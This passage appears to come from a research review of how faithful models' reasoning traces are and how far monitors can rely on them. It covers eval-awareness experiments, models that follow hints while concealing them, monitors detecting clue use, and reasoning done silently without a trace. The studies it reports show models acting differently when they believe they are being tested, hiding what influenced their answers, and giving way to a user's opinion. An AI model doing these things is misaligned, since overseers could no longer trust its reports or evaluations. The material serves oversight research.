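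Macar and colleagues studied a less artificial influence by asking Qwen3-8B whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in the name. A regression on the unedited traces linked an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men to the kinds of sentences in the reasoning. This suggests that a bias the model never states can affect its decisions through the reasoning it writes. But the regression shows only a correlation, so the sentences may not have caused the decisions.

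### Comparing edits with natural traces

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows why tests that edit a trace also need unedited text for comparison. Models sometimes write in their traces that a request looks like a test. If they behave better as a result, a safety evaluation will overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

Researchers tested eight open-weight models on 500 items from each of four benchmarks, which covered safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. They inserted a remark about being tested into traces that had none, either at the start or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted unrelated remarks about the model's own thinking at the same points. They also cut natural traces just before the first mention of testing and resampled until the model finished without mentioning it. They then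 ran each model ten times per item without any edits and compared the runs that mentioned testing with those that didn't.

Most of the effects were small as measured by Cohen's ω, on which 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Inserting the remark a third of the way through had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing natural mentions had an effect of at most 0.12. In the unedited runs, the proportions of answers differed by no more than 3.7 percentage points. Inserting the remark at the start had a larger effect, moving answers on the political questions 11.3 points toward refusing to take a side.

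The researchers suggest that models settle on a direction early and mention testing afterwards. Later insertions could also have a weak effect because models tend to ignore generic sentences that don't fit the context. The small difference between unedited runs is useful evidence because it can't result from a model rejecting foreign text. But that comparison is less well controlled than resampling, since the runs can differ in many ways before the mention appears. It also uses the majority answer in each group, so it would miss a drop from nine runs in ten to six in ten. The models rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment items to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

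The effects also differed between models and between kinds of remark, which the averages don't show. On the political questions, GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points toward left-leaning answers, while other models became less willing to answer. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that this model complied with requests from the Fortress safety benchmark 24 to 46 points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. Pooling the two kinds of remark could cancel out their effects. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached the opposite overall conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), but its causal evidence comes from one model, Kimi K2.5, on Fortress.

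Removing mentions of testing from the trace may also leave the model's awareness of the test in place. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models they studied, but that signal hardly predicted whether a model would mention testing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a more direct check on a Nemotron model that other researchers had trained to believe that evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, which label the kind of value a variable holds. The model added type hints about 70 percent of the time when told it was being tested and 12 percent when told it was in real use. The institute resampled traces that mentioned testing until the mentions were gone, and the model still used type hints about half the time. When told not to reason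 at all, it used them only about 25 percent of the time. The resampled traces therefore probably still carried some of the influence through different wording, such as remarks about professional coding standards.

In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams found the same problem in two models with similar training. After they removed every detected mention of testing, the gap in type hints between test and ordinary prompts was still 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen model. Both studies used models trained to connect testing with one simple habit, so the remaining effect may differ in size in other models. But they show that an idea can still influence a model after its usual wording is removed, and the same could be true of self-preservation in the blackmail traces.

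### The four designs side by side

| Design | What it measures | Confound it removes | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample from the same point | How outcomes change when the model writes a different sentence | Foreign text and planted errors | Sentences the model never writes; ideas that survive in other words |
| Insert a reason the question can't refute | Whether text in the trace can control the answer | Correction from facts in the question | Whether ordinary reasoning has the same control |
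| Fix the later steps or demand an immediate answer | A step's direct effect on the answer | Written correction | Silent correction; effects through later steps; reactions to contradictory text |
| Move a hinted trace to the question without the hint | How much influence the text carries | The hint's direct effect on the answer | Influence outside the text; normal commitment to an answer, unless there is a matched control |

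## Tests that leave the text of the trace unchanged

The tests described so far all interfere with the trace, even if only by cutting it short and letting the model resume. A tester can instead leave the trace alone and change the question, choose tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, or examine the model's internal activations. The model then has no tampering to notice or correct.

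### Changing the question

If a model names one fact in its trace as decisive, the tester can change that fact in the question, rerun the model from the start, and check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Position* as a check on whether a model's behavior matches its own description of that behavior. The trace passes if it explains the model's answers to both versions of the question.

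In the problem about the 5, the trace relies on the new number being 12 less than nine times the original. If the tester changes "less" to "more", the equation becomes 500 + N = 9N + 12, and the right answer is now 61. An editor's plus sign led to 61 earlier, but here 61 is correct, so the model has nothing to recover from. If the model still answers 64, it may have memorized the original problem. If it answers 61, the tester learns less, because any sound method gives 61, including one that doesn't use the written equation.

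The test is more useful when something other than the facts may have swayed the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and compare the model's answers with and without it. Another language model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer produced with the cue and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. Hase and Potts call the trace faithful if the prediction is right. They also run a simulator that sees the answer but not the trace, to find out how much the trace improves the predictions.

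In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user who ate the last donut, which their husband was saving for the morning, asks whether that was morally unacceptable. gpt-oss-120b answers yes. When the user adds the cue "I think the answer is no", the model answers no, and its trace describes the act as minor and perhaps rude. The printed trace mentions the user's opinion, although Hase and Potts write that it doesn't. But the trace doesn't give that opinion as a reason for the answer, so a reader would wrongly expect the model to answer no without the cue too.

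Hase and Potts then use the test to train the model. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it to include the cue's influence. Training makes the rewritten traces more probable and the misleading ones less probable. After training, the model writes in the donut trace that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it will defer to the user.

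On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator initially identified 12 percent of the cases where a cue had changed the answer. After training, it identified 87 percent, with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise pass by flagging every cue it saw.

The improvement was narrow. Hase and Potts scored Qwen3-235B on MMLU exam questions, using a measure that combines catching influential cues with avoiding false alarms. The score rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favor of an option, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one. Training on cues barely carried over to more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". On these, it raised the simulator's accuracy by about two points, and on SNLI the advantage of seeing the trace grew only from 1.5 to 2.4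 points.

Recovery can't distort this test, but the test measures faithfulness and provides little evidence about dependence. A model could settle on its answer before writing anything and still report truthfully that the user's opinion had influenced that answer.

### Tasks that need a trace

It is easier to show that a model depends on having a trace when it fails a task if it must answer immediately but succeeds if it can write first. The share of questions it answers correctly only with a trace is at least its accuracy with a trace minus its accuracy without one. If it scores 95 percent with a trace and 5 percent without, it needed a trace to answer at least 90 percent of the questions correctly.

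This gives a separate estimate of D in the formula D(1 − R), so a tester can work out R from the change rate in a mistake-insertion test. The estimate is rough, because a model that needs a trace may not need the specific step the tester altered.

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish post-hoc reasoning from reasoning that a model needs to compute its answer. They gave Gemini models science questions from GPQA with no hint, a simple hint that the model only had to repeat, or a complex hint that it had to decode. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. With complex hints, they chose the hinted answer hardly more often than with no hint, and when they did use the hint, they decoded it openly in the trace.

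Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. They picked 60 questions that each model could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts, so a hinted wrong answer was unlikely to be the model's own guess. Simple hints raised the rate of concealed hint-following by 3 points (gpt-oss-120b and a Nemotron model) to 38 points (GPT-5.5). Complex hints raised it by at most 5 points.

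The models may have avoided the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to. In a further experiment, nearly every model could decode such hints when allowed to write, so inability is a less likely explanation. How often a model followed hints was also separate from how often it concealed doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but GPT-5.5 concealed the largest share of those it followed.

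The evaluation organization METR ran a much larger test, described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR gave the model clues to the answers to math problems it had failed in all ten attempts. The answers are whole numbers and the problems aren't multiple choice, so a model that gets one right has almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One requires the model to count the characters in a line of dummy Latin text and add 4,002.

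METR first gave each model the clues on their own and asked for the answer without reasoning. It classed a clue as needing a trace if the model was right at most 1 percent of the time. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which the model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps of decoding it.

The standard was generous, since a trace passed if it showed every major step, even if the model never mentioned the clue. In METR's example, a model can say the numbers came from a dream and still pass, because the trace shows the calculation. Under a stricter rule that required the model to mention the clue, the traces were not reliably faithful even for complex clues.

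METR also gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem, the trace and the answer, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without one. It did almost as well on clues that a model could use without a trace, probably because a trace that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious anyway.

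METR studied Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen models. Without special prompting, Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. METR also tried prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and the results held up under this modest pressure.

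### Why need has to be measured

Some models need a trace for a task that others can do without one. Dhoot and Hao compared models' accuracy with and without a trace for five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. Most models needed a trace for hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost every model could solve short logic puzzles without a trace, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could not.

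Hints that looked harder were not necessarily harder for the models. One hint asks for the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, and versions meant to be harder use numbers of up to five digits. Models did about equally well without a trace at all three levels of difficulty. A likely reason is that the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number, so 81 × 50 gives the same result. A model that uses this shortcut has little extra work to do when the numbers are longer.

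How researchers score missing answers can also change the result. When forced to answer immediately, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B often gave no answer. Both models seemed to need a trace more when Dhoot and Hao counted those cases as failures than when they excluded them.

Even if a model needs to write a trace, it may not need what the trace says. Kang and colleagues point to earlier evidence that some of the benefit of a trace can come from the extra computation that longer outputs allow. In principle, a model could write about one thing while working on another.

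### Needed traces that leave out an influence

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, combined a changed question with tasks that need a trace. In one task, models diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. The researchers remove one fact from the question and compare how often the model gives the right diagnosis. If p₁ is the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then

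share of right answers influenced by the fact ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model gives the right diagnosis 50 percent of the time with the fact and 40 percent without it, then it used the fact in at least a fifth of the right answers it gave with the fact present. This assumes that including the fact doesn't make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by other routes. If a monitor can rely on the traces, at least a fifth of the traces for those right answers should cite the fact as a reason.

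The researchers counted only cases where the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so it couldn't have settled on the answer beforehand. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the right answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The traces almost never cited either as a reason, although models often copy all the patient's details at the start.

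Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasons in writing about the other facts and adds the patient's sex silently at the end. They took traces written without the fact and found the point where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the question, left the trace's internal state unchanged, and made the model answer. The patient's sex had only about 7 percent of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14 percent, so most of the influence came through the reasoning. Similarly, an unmentioned hint nudged many small choices in the transplanted traces of Macar and colleagues.

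So an answer can depend on a trace that omits part of what shaped it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that models reveal a factor reliably only if they have to spend many consecutive steps working on it. That would reconcile their results with METR's, because decoding a clue takes sustained work and taking account of a patient's sex does not. They haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. A model could also get a perfect score by citing every fact as important.

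### Fewer tasks need a trace

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the change, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

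Pachocki and colleagues found that models are better at reasoning without a trace when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also improve reasoning without a trace. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. If the link holds, models will need a trace for fewer and fewer tasks as training improves in the ordinary way.

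The problem about the 5 would take a competition student perhaps a minute, so GPT-6 Astra could very likely answer 64 immediately. If someone inserted a wrong sign into its trace and the answer stayed the same, that might be because the answer never depended on the trace, not because recovery hid the dependence. Testers can use harder problems as long as models still solve more by writing out their reasoning than by reasoning silently. But a hard problem usually breaks down into easier steps, and Kang and colleagues suspect that a model can still justify some of those steps after the fact. Testers also have to measure again which tasks need a trace whenever a new model comes out, because earlier results go out of date.

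### Replacing the trace's internal states

A tester can leave the words of a trace in place and remove what the model has computed from them. At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and later tokens draw on it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, run a model once with a trace and once without. They then overwrite the hidden states of the trace's tokens with states from the run without a trace, and measure how far the log-probability of a fixed answer falls. As a control, they overwrite the same number of tokens elsewhere in the prompt. If the two falls are d_trace and d_control, then

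mediation score = max(0, d_trace − d_control) / (d_trace + d_control).

With falls of 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 0.5. A score near zero is supposed to mean that the answer bypasses the trace.

The pilot used eight items and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Both factual questions scored 0, the three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13, and the three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Their text gives a mean of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, while the eight listed scores average 0.142 and reach 0.564. The model also gave the fixed answers probabilities from about five in a million down to two in a hundred billion. Long strings always have low probabilities, but the model might never have given these answers.

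A score of 0 is also ambiguous. If both falls are 2, the score is 0, even though overwriting the trace made the answer about seven times less likely. Two of the items that scored 0 showed large falls in the control, which the researchers interpreted as general fragility.

Averaging over layers also hides some of the effect. One arithmetic problem had an average score of 0.08 but reached the maximum of 1 in some layers. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced activations one layer at a time while GPT-OSS-20B solved addition problems. The model's next result mostly followed the altered number when they intervened in layers 5 to 19, but mostly stayed the same when they intervened earlier or later. They suggest that the model checks the text in its early layers and can shift away from a number that doesn't fit before it computes the result. By the last layers, it has already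 computed the result.

This leads Kang and colleagues to object more broadly that tools of this kind can change the mechanism they are meant to reveal. Earlier studies found that when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can take over, so the disabled part looks unimportant. An intervention can also activate a normally dormant pathway and make it look important. Keeping the words of the trace intact therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is working as it normally would.

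### Reading errors the model doesn't mention

A probe avoids this problem because it only reads hidden states. The one that Yuan and colleagues trained, which detected wrong traces far better than a classifier that saw only the text, computes

probability of error = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the trace, w and b are learned from 100 math problems, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

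Such a probe might help separate D from R. Suppose a tester inserts mistakes into 100 traces. The answer changes in 5 cases, the model openly corrects the mistake in 40, and it returns to its usual answer without comment in the other 55. If open corrections count as use of the trace, D could be anywhere from 45 to 100 percent, depending on how many of the 55 were silent corrections. Now suppose a perfect probe finds a sign of the error in only 33 of the 55. The model can't have corrected the error in the other 22 because it never registered it, so D is at most 78 percent and R is between 89 and 94 percent.

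Real probes are imperfect. Across nine models, their cross-validation scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. A probe might also detect how hard a problem is rather than whether the trace has gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's estimated probability of error averaged 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model they tested, the difference was in the opposite direction and not significant, but the comparison included only 14 problems.

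The probe was also trained on the models' own mistakes, so a tester would have to retrain it on inserted ones. Even then, a sign of an error wouldn't show that the model had acted on it. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 attempts by the 3B model, accuracy was 62 percent, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. They also tried to repair wrong traces by blending their hidden states equally with those from correct traces, and accuracy fell from 65 percent to zero. This is a reason for caution about replacing hidden states in general, since an answer can change simply because the new states don't fit the rest of the computation.
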